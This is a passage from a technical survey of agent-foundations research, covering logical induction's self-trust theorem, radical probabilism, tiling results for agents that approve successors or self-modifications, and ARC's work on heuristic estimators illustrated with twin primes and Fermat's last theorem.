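It should hold because a trader could otherwise exploit the agent. Suppose a share of Gₙ costs 60 cents today, but the agent expects it to cost 70 cents on day f(n). A trader could buy a share for 60 cents and sell, for 70 cents, a contract that pays whatever Gₙ costs on that day. When the day comes, the trader sells the share, uses the money to settle the contract and keeps 10 cents, whatever the price is. If the agent kept making this mistake, the trader's profits would grow without limit.

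Conservation of expected evidence isn't enough for trust, as the party who always assigned 0.2 to the truth showed. The agent also needs to know that a high later probability is a sign of truth. Roughly, the self-trust theorem is that, supposing the agent's later probability for Gₙ will be above p, its present probability for Gₙ is at least p. For example, the agent may now give a statement a probability of 0.3. Supposing that it will later give the statement more than 0.95, its present probability is already at least 0.95, apart from the shrinking error.

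### Why the threshold has to be soft

This rough version is false if taken literally. We can use a standard construction in logic to write a statement G that is true exactly when the price of G on day f(n) is below 0.5. If the agent supposes that this price will be 0.5 or more, it should give G a probability of 0, because G is false under that supposition.

As with the earlier sentence about its own present probability, the only stable value is the threshold, 0.5. Traders would buy G if its later price were clearly below 0.5 and sell if it were clearly above. For large n, the price is so close to 0.5 that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on.

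The theorem therefore replaces the sharp condition "the later price is above p" with a weight w. The weight is 0 when the later price is p or less, rises steadily as the price goes from p to p + δ, and is 1 beyond that, where δ is some small positive number. The exact result is

Eₙ(w × [Gₙ]) ≥ p × Eₙ(w), up to an error that shrinks to zero,

where [Gₙ] is 1 if Gₙ is true and 0 if it is false.

Suppose the agent thinks the later price of the paradoxical sentence G is equally likely to be 0.4999 or 0.5001, and the weight rises linearly from 0 at a price of 0.49 to 1 at 0.51. The two cases then have weights 0.495 and 0.505. G is true only in the first, so its weighted probability is 0.495, which is above the required 0.49. A sharp threshold at 0.5 would discard the first case and keep only the second, in which G is certainly false.

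The theorem compares two products without dividing by Eₙ(w). When the agent thinks the later price is very unlikely to exceed p, both products are close to zero, and the error can be larger than either. The theorem is therefore least informative about later beliefs that would greatly surprise the agent.

### How much of the 2013 formula it recovers

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff conjectured a formula for when a parent agent should trust its successor. If the parent supposes that its successor will take an action and expect x from it, the parent should also expect x. Logical induction has a similar property when the successor is the agent's own later self.

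The result behind self-trust applies to any quantity X between 0 and 1, such as a rescaled payoff, as well as to statements:

Eₙ(w × X) ≈ Eₙ(w × the expected value of X on day f(n)).

If w picks out the cases where the later expectation is close to 0.7, the agent's present expectation in those cases is also close to 0.7. The agent doesn't need to predict what it will work out in the meantime, so the result meets the requirement that a parent approve a successor without foreseeing its conclusions. The result also holds at every threshold, as the parent in the coin case needed. Because the prover withdraws nothing, the agent's later self has every theorem its earlier self had, so the problem of the forgotten ring on Tweety's leg doesn't arise for theorems.

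The weight w can be any number from 0 to 1 that an efficient program calculates from the prices up to day f(n), provided it varies continuously with them. Suppose w is 1 when a suggester proposes an action and 0 otherwise. If the suggester chooses its proposals by such a calculation, then as n grows it cannot systematically pick the actions that the later self overrates. This covers part of the coin case. But the theorem applies only to suggesters that are no more capable than the traders, and the suggester that had computed a distant digit of π may have done a calculation that no efficient program can do.

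The 2013 formula also concerns an agent that acts, whereas a logical inductor only assigns probabilities. In the theorem, an efficient program writes out the list of quantities X, and nobody has to choose between them. A full theory would have to explain how the agent chooses its actions and how it assesses actions it won't take. The formula also assumes that the successor expects exactly x, the sharp condition that fails for the paradoxical statement.

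### No date for the guarantees

Apart from results about the limit itself, these guarantees are that an error becomes as small as we like after some day N, with no bound on N. Garrabrant and his co-authors also prove that no program can supply such a bound in general. Suppose a program could compute, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of 1. We could then test any statement by searching for a proof while watching its price. If the price was outside a margin after the day computed for that margin, the statement would not be a theorem. The price of a statement that PA doesn't prove settles below 1, so this test would always give an answer. It would therefore decide what PA can prove, which is impossible.

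An agent therefore cannot generally tell whether its self-trust is reliable yet. For an agent that conditions and knows all the consequences of its beliefs, the 2 per cent bound on the chance that a belief of 0.99 collapses holds from the first day, but the logical induction criterion gives no such bound for any particular day.

The guarantees about current and later beliefs also apply to lists of statements that an efficient program can write out, and each list can have finitely many exceptions. An agent that has to decide about one statement, such as the claim that a particular successor design is safe, can put it on many lists, but it cannot establish that the statement comes after the exceptions on any of them.

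Statements can be priced correctly and still all turn out false together. *Logical Induction* describes a list of statements in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where one unpredictable digit of π settles every statement in a block. If the statements in a block are all true unless its digit is a 7, the right price for each is 0.9, but in about one block in ten they are all false. An agent that had accepted a billion of them at a threshold of 0.9 could have to give them all up at once. Its record would then look terrible until the next block was settled, even though it had priced every statement correctly.

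The algorithm is far too slow to use because it finds its prices by brute-force search. It also cannot concentrate on the statements that matter for a decision. Garrabrant and his co-authors call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and compare it to Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can run but which has inspired practical methods.

### Why these changes are not conditioning

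When the prover releases a theorem t, an agent that conditions changes its probability for x to P(x and t)/P(t). A logical inductor's next price for x need not equal this ratio, because the price also reflects another day's computing and newly included traders. It can therefore change even on a day when the prover releases nothing relevant. Early on, an inductor that hasn't yet learned how "and" works for these statements might price "x and t" at 0.12 and t at 0.01, which would make the ratio 1,200 per cent, an impossible probability.

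(It is possible to condition a logical inductor. If we cap the ratio at 1 and use it as the price of x every day, the result is a logical inductor for PA with t as an extra axiom. But these are the prices of a second market, and they don't determine what the first will do after the prover releases t.)

Demski and Garrabrant write that an agent smaller than its world has to update in ways that don't fit the Bayesian framework, and that this ruins many theoretical guarantees. Logical induction restores several of these guarantees in approximate form. Demski's 2020 result about listeners doesn't apply to it, because that result covers only agents that update by conditioning.

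Logical induction also makes the dilemma of the two updates less serious. In the earlier example, the agent's conditional probability for x was 1/3, but it moved to 3/8 on proving the implication. Suppose a logical inductor kept doing this with new pairs of statements. Before each proof, a trader could buy one share of "x and t" and sell a third of a share of t, which would cost nothing overall at the agent's prices. If the prover then refutes t, both sides of the trade are worth nothing. If it proves t, the trader holds the equivalent of a share of x, worth 3/8, and owes 1/3, so it gains 1/24 of a dollar. The agent would eventually have to stop making this mistake, but it may go on departing from conditioning in ways whose direction no efficient trader can predict.

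### Radical probabilism

The question of whether an agent may depart from conditioning is older than logical induction. Richard Jeffrey held that an agent can rationally change its beliefs without first learning a proposition for certain. He called this view radical probabilism, and in 2020 Demski explained it at length and connected it with logical induction.

Suppose the agent at the reserve glimpses Tweety at dusk. The shape looks like a penguin's, and the agent's probability for "Tweety is a penguin" rises from 0.02 to 0.5. The agent hasn't learned that Tweety is a penguin, and it may be unable to say exactly what it saw. Jeffrey's rule keeps the conditional probabilities fixed and reweights them, so the probability that Tweety flies becomes 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 950/980, or about 0.48.

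A defender of conditioning can answer that the agent did learn something for certain, namely that it had this visual impression or that its program received a certain message from the camera, and that it should condition on that. Demski replied that the agent would then have to model everything that might go wrong in its senses and memory, and that the usual guarantees for Bayesian learning require the true world to be among the possibilities the agent considers. It is also hard to separate observations from internal steps when an agent changes its mind by thinking longer. One reader objected that there must be some boundary where signals end and the machinery of updating begins. Demski liked Jeffrey's idea of doing without the boundary, but conceded that he had not seen Jeffrey show how.

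Almost any change of belief fits Jeffrey's rule if we divide the possibilities finely enough, as long as nothing rises from a probability of zero. The constraints on rational change therefore have to come from elsewhere.

The main objection to radical probabilism is that a bookmaker can use a diachronic Dutch book to make a sure profit from any agent whose rule for changing its beliefs differs from conditioning, as with the move from 1/3 to 3/8. Demski answers that the bookmaker must know in advance how the agent will change its mind. When logical uncertainty isn't involved, he would consider only bookmakers who know the agent's present beliefs but not its future ones. Such a bookmaker can't be sure of a profit from an agent that follows no rule known in advance.

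A reader asked what would stop a much more powerful bookmaker from working out how the agent will change its mind. Demski agreed that ruling this out makes little sense once logical uncertainty matters, because future beliefs may be computable from past ones. For that case he adopted the standard of logical induction, under which there is a problem only if some bookmaker, using a strategy that can be computed efficiently, can make its winnings grow without limit. The bookmaker need not be certain of a profit on any single bet.

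This is a good answer to the claim that every departure from conditioning is irrational, but it doesn't protect the agent from every trader. A trader with enough computing power to run the inductor's program ahead of time could foresee its price changes and profit without limit. A bounded agent can hardly avoid this, and how much it matters depends on which traders the agent faces.

Radical probabilism is stricter than conditioning in one respect, because it requires an agent's beliefs to settle eventually. Suppose an agent is certain that a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and considers the two equally likely. The coin lands heads once, then tails 5 times, heads 25 times, tails 125 times and so on. Each head doubles the odds on two-thirds and each tail halves them. The odds are 16 to 1 against two-thirds after 6 tosses, about 2 million to 1 in favour after 31,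 and overwhelmingly against again after 156. The agent conditions correctly throughout, but its belief never settles because neither possibility describes the coin. A trader could exploit these swings by buying low and selling high, so the logical induction criterion rules them out.

Under radical probabilism, the diner who expects to forget the spaghetti and the person about to take LSQ should still discount their later beliefs. In Demski's account, an agent trusts the next result of a process that it regards as sound, and a disruption of that process removes the reason for trust. He admits that this account is his interpretation and doesn't follow from the axioms.

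The self-trust theorem applies only to a logical inductor's own algorithm, as mathematically defined. If a cosmic ray has altered the computer's memory, the numbers stored there tomorrow may not be the algorithm's output, and the theorem doesn't apply to them. Demski says that two different logical inductors need not trust each other, even if one has had vastly longer to think. Relying on an unpublished theorem, he adds that they do come to trust each other on matters where they get enough feedback, but he sees no reason why they should on statements that nobody can ever settle. An agent that builds a successor with a different algorithm, or with the same algorithm and a different list of traders, therefore cannot justify trusting it by self-trust alone.

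## Attempts to prove that a probabilistic agent trusts its successor, 2018 to 2026

In 2018 Sam Eisenstat proved that an agent using a logical inductor can learn to prefer its own future choices to those of certain simpler programs. A researcher who posts as Diffractor published the proof that June, along with a list of obstacles to proving a more general result.

Eisenstat's agent chooses 0 or 1 at every step, and a known formula turns the infinite sequence of choices into a utility between 0 and 1. The formula must be computable and continuous, so that a long enough run of early choices determines the utility to within any given margin. At each step, the agent uses the inductor to compare the expected utilities of choosing 0 and choosing 1, assuming it follows its own rule afterwards, and picks the choice with the higher expected utility.

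Suppose the agent could let another program, B, make its next five choices before taking over again. Under the theorem's conditions, the agent's expected gain from doing this eventually shrinks to zero or becomes negative. The theorem rescales the utility because later choices affect it less and less, and every such gain would otherwise vanish trivially. If B makes only one choice, it can't pick an option that looks better to the agent than the agent's own pick, because the agent has already compared both options. If B makes several, the agent expects its later self to make the same comparison, and a logical inductor's present expectations approximately match the ones it expects to have later.

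The theorem also requires an environment where the agent's expectation from "whatever I choose" approaches its expectation from the option it actually chooses, even supposing that B made the last few choices. An environment would violate this condition if it simulated the agent and gave a reward of 0 for the option the agent chooses and 1 for the other. The agent would expect 0 from making a choice, but about 1/2 from each option, because it can't predict which one it will choose.

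B must be a program that an efficient trader can run in advance and that doesn't depend on the inductor's prices. The agent therefore learns to trust itself over programs it can already predict, which excludes any successor as capable as itself. The number of choices it hands over must also stay fixed. Five choices allow 32 possible histories, and the inductor's expectations must become accurate for all of them. If the number of choices grew over time, new histories might appear faster than the inductor learned to handle the old ones.

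Forgetting can also break the argument, as it did with the red ring on Tweety's leg. If a later self has forgotten that B took over and assumes it made its usual choices, the present agent can't rely on that later self's opinion of how things are going.

### Assuming that one's own choice is not bad news

Two months later, in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* (2018), Diffractor tried to cover successors more generally. At each step, the agent picks an action and the program that will make the next decision. Diffractor argues that, under four assumptions, an agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a successor of another kind. If it breaks ties in favour of its own kind, it tiles for ever, meaning that every successor in the chain is of that kind.

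One assumption is that the agent expects as much from "I take an action" as from the action it is about to take. This agent conditions on its own action, so it avoids the trap in the punishing environment, where it expects 0 both from each option and from choosing.

Another assumption is fairness. When the agent learns that it takes a certain action, its expectations about that action and those that follow must not change. Diffractor had hostile predictors in mind, but the assumption also rules out defeaters like the suggester's proposal in the 2013 coin case.

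The agent must also be able to compute the next move of any program it might hand control to. Diffractor gives the example of an environment that rewards a dance whose steps the agent only half remembers. Another program knows the dance, so handing control to it looks better than making any particular move. If the agent can compute that program's next move, it can copy the move and keep control. This is less demanding than predicting the program's whole future, but the agent would still be unable to do it for a successor far more powerful than itself.

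The last assumption is that the agent trusts its later expectations. Its expected utility, supposing that it took action x, must equal its present estimate of what it will later expect on the same supposition. Diffractor called the general form of this assumption "emphatically false", but thought it plausible when the later agent is certain to know whether the supposition is true. A commenter objected that a logical inductor never becomes certain of some true statements that PA leaves open. Diffractor replied that the proof needs the assumption only for the agent's last action, which the later agent will have observed. Diffractor also said they had become less confident that the assumption holds for every supposition.

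Besides the four assumptions, the proof requires exact equalities, which a logical inductor satisfies only in the limit. The proof also fails if the agent sometimes acts at random to learn, but an agent that never experiments may have meaningless expectations about actions it never takes. Diffractor found no way to resolve this conflict.

### Updateless decisions

Demski and colleagues took a different approach in *Understanding Trust*, which they present as a set of mathematical sketches. The paper grew out of a project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme where four students had been working with Demski since January, according to *Understanding Trust Overview Presentations* (2025). The agents in the paper use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent uses its original probabilities to judge which response to an observation it would have wanted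 to commit to beforehand, and responds that way. In Slepnev's example with the digit of π, it pays the $100.

In UDT 1.1, the agent chooses a whole policy at once, assigning a response to every observation it might make. In UDT 1.0, it considers one observation at a time. It uses its original probabilities to evaluate each available action as a response to that observation, and takes the best one.

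Updateless agents avoid one way of losing conclusions. If an agent judges from the start that it should refuse an action after seeing tails, it doesn't have to retract that judgment when it sees tails. But under UDT 1.0, the best response to one observation may depend on how the agent responds to another, and the agent's beliefs about its own choices can still overturn its conclusions.

Demski and colleagues illustrate this with two buttons. An agent presses a green or a red button, loses its memory of doing so, and then presses again. It knows the payoffs and which press it is making. Suppose that, when it considers either press, it assigns a probability of 0.2 to the other press being green.

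| | Second press green | Second press red |
|---|---|---|
| First press green | $10 | $0 |
| First press red | $0 | $5 |
| First press unknown (20 per cent green) | $2 | $4 |

Under UDT 1.1 the agent presses green twice and gets $10. Under UDT 1.0 it presses red twice and gets $5, because for each press it expects $4 from red and $2 from green. It would press green only if it thought the other press had a probability above 1/3 of being green. An agent using UDT 1.0 therefore has a reason to modify itself to use UDT 1.1.

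### Three tiling theorems

Demski and colleagues say that an agent trusts its later self if it does not want to modify that self when it can. In their model, a self-modifying action forces the agent to respond in a specified way to other observations. The theorems give conditions under which the agent does not strictly prefer any such action.

Theorem 1, which covers UDT 1.1, assumes that utility depends only on what the agent does, not on how it comes to do it. Every policy with self-modification then has an equally good counterpart without it that produces the same outward behaviour, so the agent gains nothing by modifying itself. The theorem is correct, but the agent never trusts a later decision, because it makes all its decisions in advance. Deciding everything in advance conflicts with the Vingean principle, under which a parent must approve a successor without working out its actions.

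Theorem 2 covers UDT 1.0 and adds an assumption called Policy Coordination, under which, if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its responses must also look at least as good as the agent's when judged separately. The button agent violates this assumption because pressing green twice is the better policy, but each green press looks worse on its own. Demski and colleagues find the theorem unsatisfying because the agent trusts itself only by assuming, without justification, that its own decisions are good.

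Theorem 3 also covers UDT 1.0, but the agent has to reason about its decision rule. It has five assumptions:

- Limited Self-Modification: a self-modifying action changes exactly one response, to some other observation, and cannot force a further self-modification.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: a self-modifying action is worth as much as an outwardly identical action that changes nothing, supposing that the agent will respond later in the way the modification would have forced.
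- Faith in Joint Argmax: the agent expects at least as much from "the later response that belongs to the best pair of actions" as from that best pair itself.
- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the later response that looks best on its own also belongs to the best pair.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it will choose whichever response its rule puts first, although it need not know which one that is.

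("Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option with the highest value.)

The proof starts from Fine-Grained Fairness, which implies that a self-modification is worth no more than some pair of an ordinary action now and a response later, and therefore no more than the best such pair. Faith in Joint Argmax lets the agent replace the concrete later response in that best pair with the description "whatever belongs to the best pair". Action Coordination changes this description to "whatever looks best on its own", which, by Knowledge of Decision Procedure, is what the agent will do anyway. The self-modification is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action now.

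This improves on Theorem 2 because the agent can approve its later choice without knowing what it will be. But each of the last three assumptions removes a difficulty that a bounded agent would face.

### Where the proof excludes defeaters

An appendix to *Understanding Trust* proves a similar result, Theorem 4, from a stronger assumption called Naive Action Coordination. The agent must be certain that learning one of its responses would not change which response is best elsewhere. This assumption makes the inference monotonic, since adding a premise about the agent's own behaviour cannot overturn the conclusion that a response is best.

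The button agent shows what happens without it. Considering the second press alone, the agent concludes that red is best. The fact that the first press was green is a defeater for that conclusion, because if the agent learned it, green would be best, earning $10 while red earned nothing.

If the agent can press green the first time and also rewire itself to press green the second time, doing both is worth $10 under Fine-Grained Fairness. Given a green first press, the best second press is also worth $10. The next step of the proof requires Faith in Argmax, the appendix's version of the assumption about later choices. That assumption holds here because the agent can see from the table that "whatever is best given a green first press" means green, so it expects $10 under that description too.

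Naive Action Coordination would let the agent replace this description with "whatever looks best on its own", but red is what looks best on its own. An agent that hasn't yet worked this out still gives green a probability of 0.2, so it expects $2 from pressing green first and not rewiring itself. An agent that has worked it out expects nothing from doing so. The proof fails because it requires $10 to be no more than $2. The agent's best option without rewiring is to press red first, for an expected $4, so it will rewire itself.

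Action Coordination is a weaker condition than Naive Action Coordination, but it fails here too. Suppose the agent instead gave the other press a 0.9 probability of being green. The second press would then be worth $9 if green and $0.50 if red. Green is also part of the best pair, so Action Coordination would hold once the agent had calculated these values. The agent would then be certain that it would press green the second time, and rewiring would add nothing to the $10 it already expected. Naive Action Coordination would still fail, because a red first press would make red the better second press.

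Choices often have to match. Someone who buys a bolt in the morning and a nut in the afternoon cannot judge the nut without knowing which bolt they bought. Theorem 3 applies to such cases only when the agent's separate judgements already lead it to the best combination.

Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure both require certainty, not just high probability. An agent that is certain of something stays certain when it conditions on any event with positive probability, but one that is 99 per cent sure may not stay that confident. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent sure that it will follow its rule later, and is considering an action that it has a 1 per cent chance of taking now. If it thinks that only a hardware fault would make it take that action, then supposing that it takes the action reduces its confidence in the rule to zero. The damage bound allows this, since a doubt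 of 0.01 divided by a probability of 0.01 is 1.

### Knowing how good an unknown choice will be

Faith in Joint Argmax is an assumption about how an agent rates a choice it has not yet calculated. Before searching for its next move, a chess program might give "whatever move I choose" a 70 per cent chance of winning, even though a search would find a move that it gives a 90 per cent chance. The assumption requires the program to give at least 90 per cent before the search. Demski and colleagues, who also use the chess comparison, admit that this almost violates the Vingean principle, because the agent's estimate must be as good as if it already knew the choice.

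The assumption sets no upper limit on what the agent expects from its later choices, so an agent that expects too much satisfies it easily. The verifier in the coin case, which expects $30 from actions that bring $10, would see no reason to change its later self. The theorem shows that the agent doesn't want to modify itself, but whether its confidence is justified depends on how good its original probabilities are.

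The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. The 2013 system by Christiano and his co-authors allows this but is not computationally feasible. Demski and colleagues think that Limited Self-Modification could be relaxed considerably, though not dropped. An agent that learns from experience cannot find out whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it never sees all the consequences.

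### Treating a change of mind as an observation

Demski and colleagues use logical induction to deal with calculation directly, which raises two difficulties for an updateless agent. A logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything, so the agent should not be bound by what it would have wanted to commit to at the start. It is also unclear what counts as the observation the agent is responding to when it changes its mind by thinking.

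On the early prices, the paper uses a variant of Slepnev's example in which the coin has an unknown bias, and the agent is asked to pay $10 on heads and can win $100 on tails. The predictor first shows the agent some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would have done after those same tosses, the agent should learn from them and agree to pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and always agree. Demski and colleagues want the agent to treat its calculations similarly, using the results unless it has a good reason not to. They do not yet know how to achieve this.

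For the second difficulty, they describe Bayesian logical induction, an unpublished construction by Eisenstat. It treats the agent's complete list of prices on a given day as the observation. A statement of the whole list is too long for the inductor to have priced by that day. The prices of such long statements can be set freely without violating the criterion of *Logical Induction*, provided that the inductor prices enough short statements.

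Eisenstat uses this freedom to impose the reflection principle. If the agent supposes that its price list on some later day will be Q, it must give each statement the price it has in Q. If it supposes lists for two different days, it must use the prices in the later one. Conservation of expected evidence must also hold, meaning that a statement's price today equals the expected value of its price tomorrow. For example, if a statement's price is 0.6 today and will be either 0.8 or 0.5 tomorrow, the agent must give the rise a probability of 1/3 and the fall 2/3.

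When tomorrow comes and the price is 0.8, the agent has conditioned on the fact that its new list is the one with 0.8 in it. Every change of belief becomes an update on evidence, even if the agent only thought for longer. (The construction rounds prices so that each day has finitely many possible lists, and it requires an inductor whose prices already obey the logic of "and", "or" and "not".)

But the agent learns its new prices only after the inductor has computed them, so the construction describes changes of mind without guiding them. Its conditions also permit a useless solution in which the agent is certain that tomorrow's list of prices will be the same as today's. Conservation of expected evidence then holds trivially, but the agent gives probability zero to every price change that actually occurs. For example, it gives a belief of 0.99 no chance of ever falling to 0.5, even though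 this may happen. Meanwhile, the inductor's prices for shorter statements may correctly predict that prices will change. Demski and colleagues conclude that the proposal still lacks some conditions for connecting the two sets of beliefs.

A UDT agent would also need sensible expectations about what happens if it responds to a given price list with a given action. They suggest requiring that the agent's expectations add up properly and that it believe each instance of a general claim to the extent that it believes the claim. They conjecture that some version of these conditions would allow a more realistic tiling theorem. In earlier work from 2023, Demski and Martín Soto produced a version of UDT for logical inductors, but it was not very good, and they did not produce such a theorem.

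### Later work

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) returns to proofs and suggests that a program can approve its successors by proving that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly. Payor expects the method to be brittle. Because the method relies on proof, it does not address conclusions that are only probable.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* is a more direct follow-up to Theorem 3. This undated note, which cites a manuscript from September 2025, is on the personal website of Ed, a self-described doctoral student in mathematics who gives no surname. Nothing on the site indicates that anyone has reviewed the proofs, and some of them have gaps.

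The note's opening result is sound. If Faith in Joint Argmax fails by some amount and the other assumptions hold exactly, the agent's preference for modifying itself can be no larger than that amount. The proof of Theorem 3 uses Faith in Joint Argmax only once, so the error does not grow. The chess program that undervalues its next move by 20 percentage points might prefer a self-modification by at most 20 points.

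Ed then argues that learning can remove the error. The agent faces the same decision repeatedly and tests hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended pair of actions and a promised reward. Under the note's conditions, the average shortfall from the best pair shrinks to zero. This agent chooses its two actions together, as in UDT 1.1, but a later step of the proof assumes it chooses them one at a time, as in UDT 1.0. With the buttons, the two methods can lead to different choices, so a result about one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

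A second gap concerns the requirement that the agent be certain of its rule. The note instead allows a doubt that shrinks as the agent learns, and uses the damage bound to limit the doubt after conditioning on an action. This works if the action's probability stays above some positive level. But the proof also needs the bound for actions that the agent ends up never taking, whose probability approaches zero. Conditional on such an action, the agent's doubt about its rule might remain large however much it learns.

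The note does not remove the need for coordination either. One version requires that the agent's choices in different situations carry no information about each other, and that one action be best whatever the agent does elsewhere. Ed gives an example to show that the second condition isn't enough alone. Depending on the agent's other choice, the first action yields 0.9 or 0.2 and the second yields 0.8 or 0.1, so the first is better by 0.1 either way. But if taking the first is a sign that the other choice will be unfavourable, and taking the second is a sign that it will be favourable, the agent expects 0.2 from the first and 0.8 from the second.

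A weaker version allows the choices to carry information about each other, but the agent's action must still be the best one whatever the other choice is. No action in the button table meets this condition, because the best button is the one that matches the other choice. As in Naive Action Coordination, learning about the other choice must not overturn the agent's conclusion.

In the remaining version, the agent commits to trying every combination of actions infinitely many times, but less and less often. Given enough rounds with the buttons, it would discover that pressing green twice yields the most. Exploration invalidated Diffractor's proof, which required the agent to take the best action every time, but here the exploratory rounds become too rare to affect the average. The agent can also test a self-modification without carrying it out, by making the choices the modification would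 force, although this relies on Fine-Grained Fairness. The agent cannot explore this way when it faces a decision only once, or when one of the combinations would destroy it.

The guarantee also applies only to the average over many rounds, which can shrink to zero even if the agent strongly prefers to rewire itself in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. If the rewiring is irreversible, acting on that preference once ends the tiling.

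All versions assume that the agent and its modified self use the same inductor. A successor with its own inductor would have a second set of prices, and the proof would need a reason for the agent to trust them. Ed does not resolve this, but suggests that the agent might tell the successor which comparisons its beliefs must get right, without trying to predict the successor's actions.

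## Heuristic arguments that later arguments can overturn, 2022 to 2026

Mathematicians often trust estimates they cannot prove, but would abandon them if someone pointed out a relationship they had missed. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask whether such reasoning could have rules as exact as those of proof. All three worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation. They accept that a single argument can overturn a confident estimate, and look for conditions under which it should.

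Heuristic arguments start from the presumption of independence. If we know how likely A and B each are, but nothing about how they are related, we estimate the chance of both by multiplying the two probabilities. The mathematician Terence Tao had stated this presumption in much the same form in 2012. It holds only until an argument shows that A and B are related.

### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but we can estimate how many there are below N. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both are true with probability 1/(ln x)². Using the density at N for all the numbers below it gives N/(ln N)² pairs, or about 5,240 for N = 1,000,000. Using the density at each number instead gives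 a better estimate of about 6,250.

But the two events are related, because if x is odd, so is x + 2. Two unrelated numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, whereas x and x + 2 are both odd half the time, so the estimate should double. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. The chance that neither of two unrelated numbers is a multiple of 3 is 4/9, but for x and x + 2 it is 1/3, because x must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. This multiplies the estimate by 3/4. For any prime p above 2, the factor is p(p − 2)/(p − 1)².

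| Arguments taken into account | New factor | Estimated pairs below 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Density of primes only | | 6,250 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 2 | 12,490 |
| Divisibility by 3 | 3/4 | 9,370 |
| Divisibility by 5 | 15/16 | 8,780 |
| Divisibility by all larger primes | about 0.94 | 8,250 |

The true number is 8,169. The final estimate is very close, but the argument about divisibility by 2, though valid, at first made the estimate worse.

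The same method fails completely for pairs of primes x and x + 1. It again estimates 6,250 pairs below a million, and gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. Then we notice that one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues conclude that these probabilities measure only one kind of uncertainty. They allow for chance, such as finding no twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, where we expect about one pair, but not for a relationship that nobody has noticed yet.

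Fermat's last theorem gives examples of both small and total revisions. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. For n = 4, presuming independence gives a 2.8 per cent chance of a solution. Finding no solution with a = 6 lowers this to 2.3 per cent. Any multiple of a solution is also a solution, so we need only look for solutions without a common factor, which lowers the chance to 1.4 per cent. Allowing for how fourth powers are spread out raises it to 1.7 per cent, and allowing for their remainders on division by 5 raises it to 2.2 per cent. A modest number of further checks lowers it to about 0.01 per cent.

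For n = 3, the method predicts infinitely many solutions, with about three among numbers up to a million. A search finds none, which would happen by chance about 5 per cent of the time. The explanation is a formula that turns any solution into a larger one. Analysis shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability of a solution drops from 1 to 0.

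### What an estimator should do

A heuristic estimator is a program that takes a mathematical quantity Y and a set of arguments Π and returns an estimate, written G(Y | Π). It resembles a proof checker, except that it always gives a number, even when Π is empty. It does not look for arguments itself. A single proof is enough to establish a claim, but one heuristic argument may undermine another, so the estimator must be able to combine several.

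Christiano and colleagues want an estimator to have six properties:

- Constants: its estimate of a number that is written out is that number.
- Linearity: its estimate of aX + bY is a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y.
- Respect for proofs: given a proof that X is at least 0, its estimate of X is at least 0, whatever other arguments it receives.
- Irrelevance: an argument that has no bearing on X does not change its estimate of X.
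- Order and repetition: presenting the same arguments in another order, or more than once, changes nothing.
- Presumption of independence: if no argument connects X and Y, its estimate of XY is the product of its estimates of X and Y.

They stated the irrelevance and independence conditions only informally, and they knew of no estimator with all six properties. Simple candidates fail, such as an estimator that always takes the midpoint of the proven range for a quantity. If A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove more, this estimator gives 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates add up to 2, although the four quantities always add up to 1.

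Their best candidate, cumulant propagation, keeps track of the relationships that the arguments point out and treats all others as zero. It satisfies every condition except respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each average 0 and their squares each average 1. An argument shows that XY and YZ both average 0.9, but nothing is known about XZ, so the method assumes that it averages 0. The estimated average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

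1 + 4 + 1 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2,

which is impossible for a square. Raising the answer to 0 would respect the proof, but it would throw away what the estimator had learned. It would also break linearity, because the separate estimates would still add up to −1.2. A better guess for XZ is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the total 0.42. This repair works when the missing information concerns pairs of quantities. For larger groups, Christiano and colleagues know of no repair that avoids an exponential increase in computation.

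Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), examines the conflict for circuits that combine yes-or-no inputs. One algorithm in the thesis satisfies both linearity and respect for proofs by listing all the constraints they impose and solving for numbers that fit. But uninformative arguments can change its estimates, so it violates the irrelevance condition.

### Why this is not conditioning

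G(Y | Π) is not a conditional probability, despite the notation, because the estimator has not assigned a probability to being shown an argument. For example, it has no probability for being shown that one of x and x + 1 is even, so it cannot condition on this.

The damage bound therefore doesn't apply. Unlike an agent that conditions, an estimator can lower a probability from 1 to 0 after one argument, as it should for consecutive primes. The drawback is that the lifetime limit on collapsing beliefs doesn't apply either. An estimator's probability of 0.99 doesn't indicate how likely a defeater is.

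Logical inductors also differ from estimators in how they respond to new arguments. An inductor learns which prediction methods have worked, so it would eventually rely on heuristic arguments that had a good record. But it would not automatically revise its probability for "there are infinitely many twin primes" when given the argument from prime density, whereas an estimator should respond to the argument's content immediately.

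We also cannot require every valid argument to improve the estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the initial estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2. If all eight combinations are equally likely, learning A's value makes the estimate worse in a quarter of cases, although it reduces the average squared error from 3 to 2.

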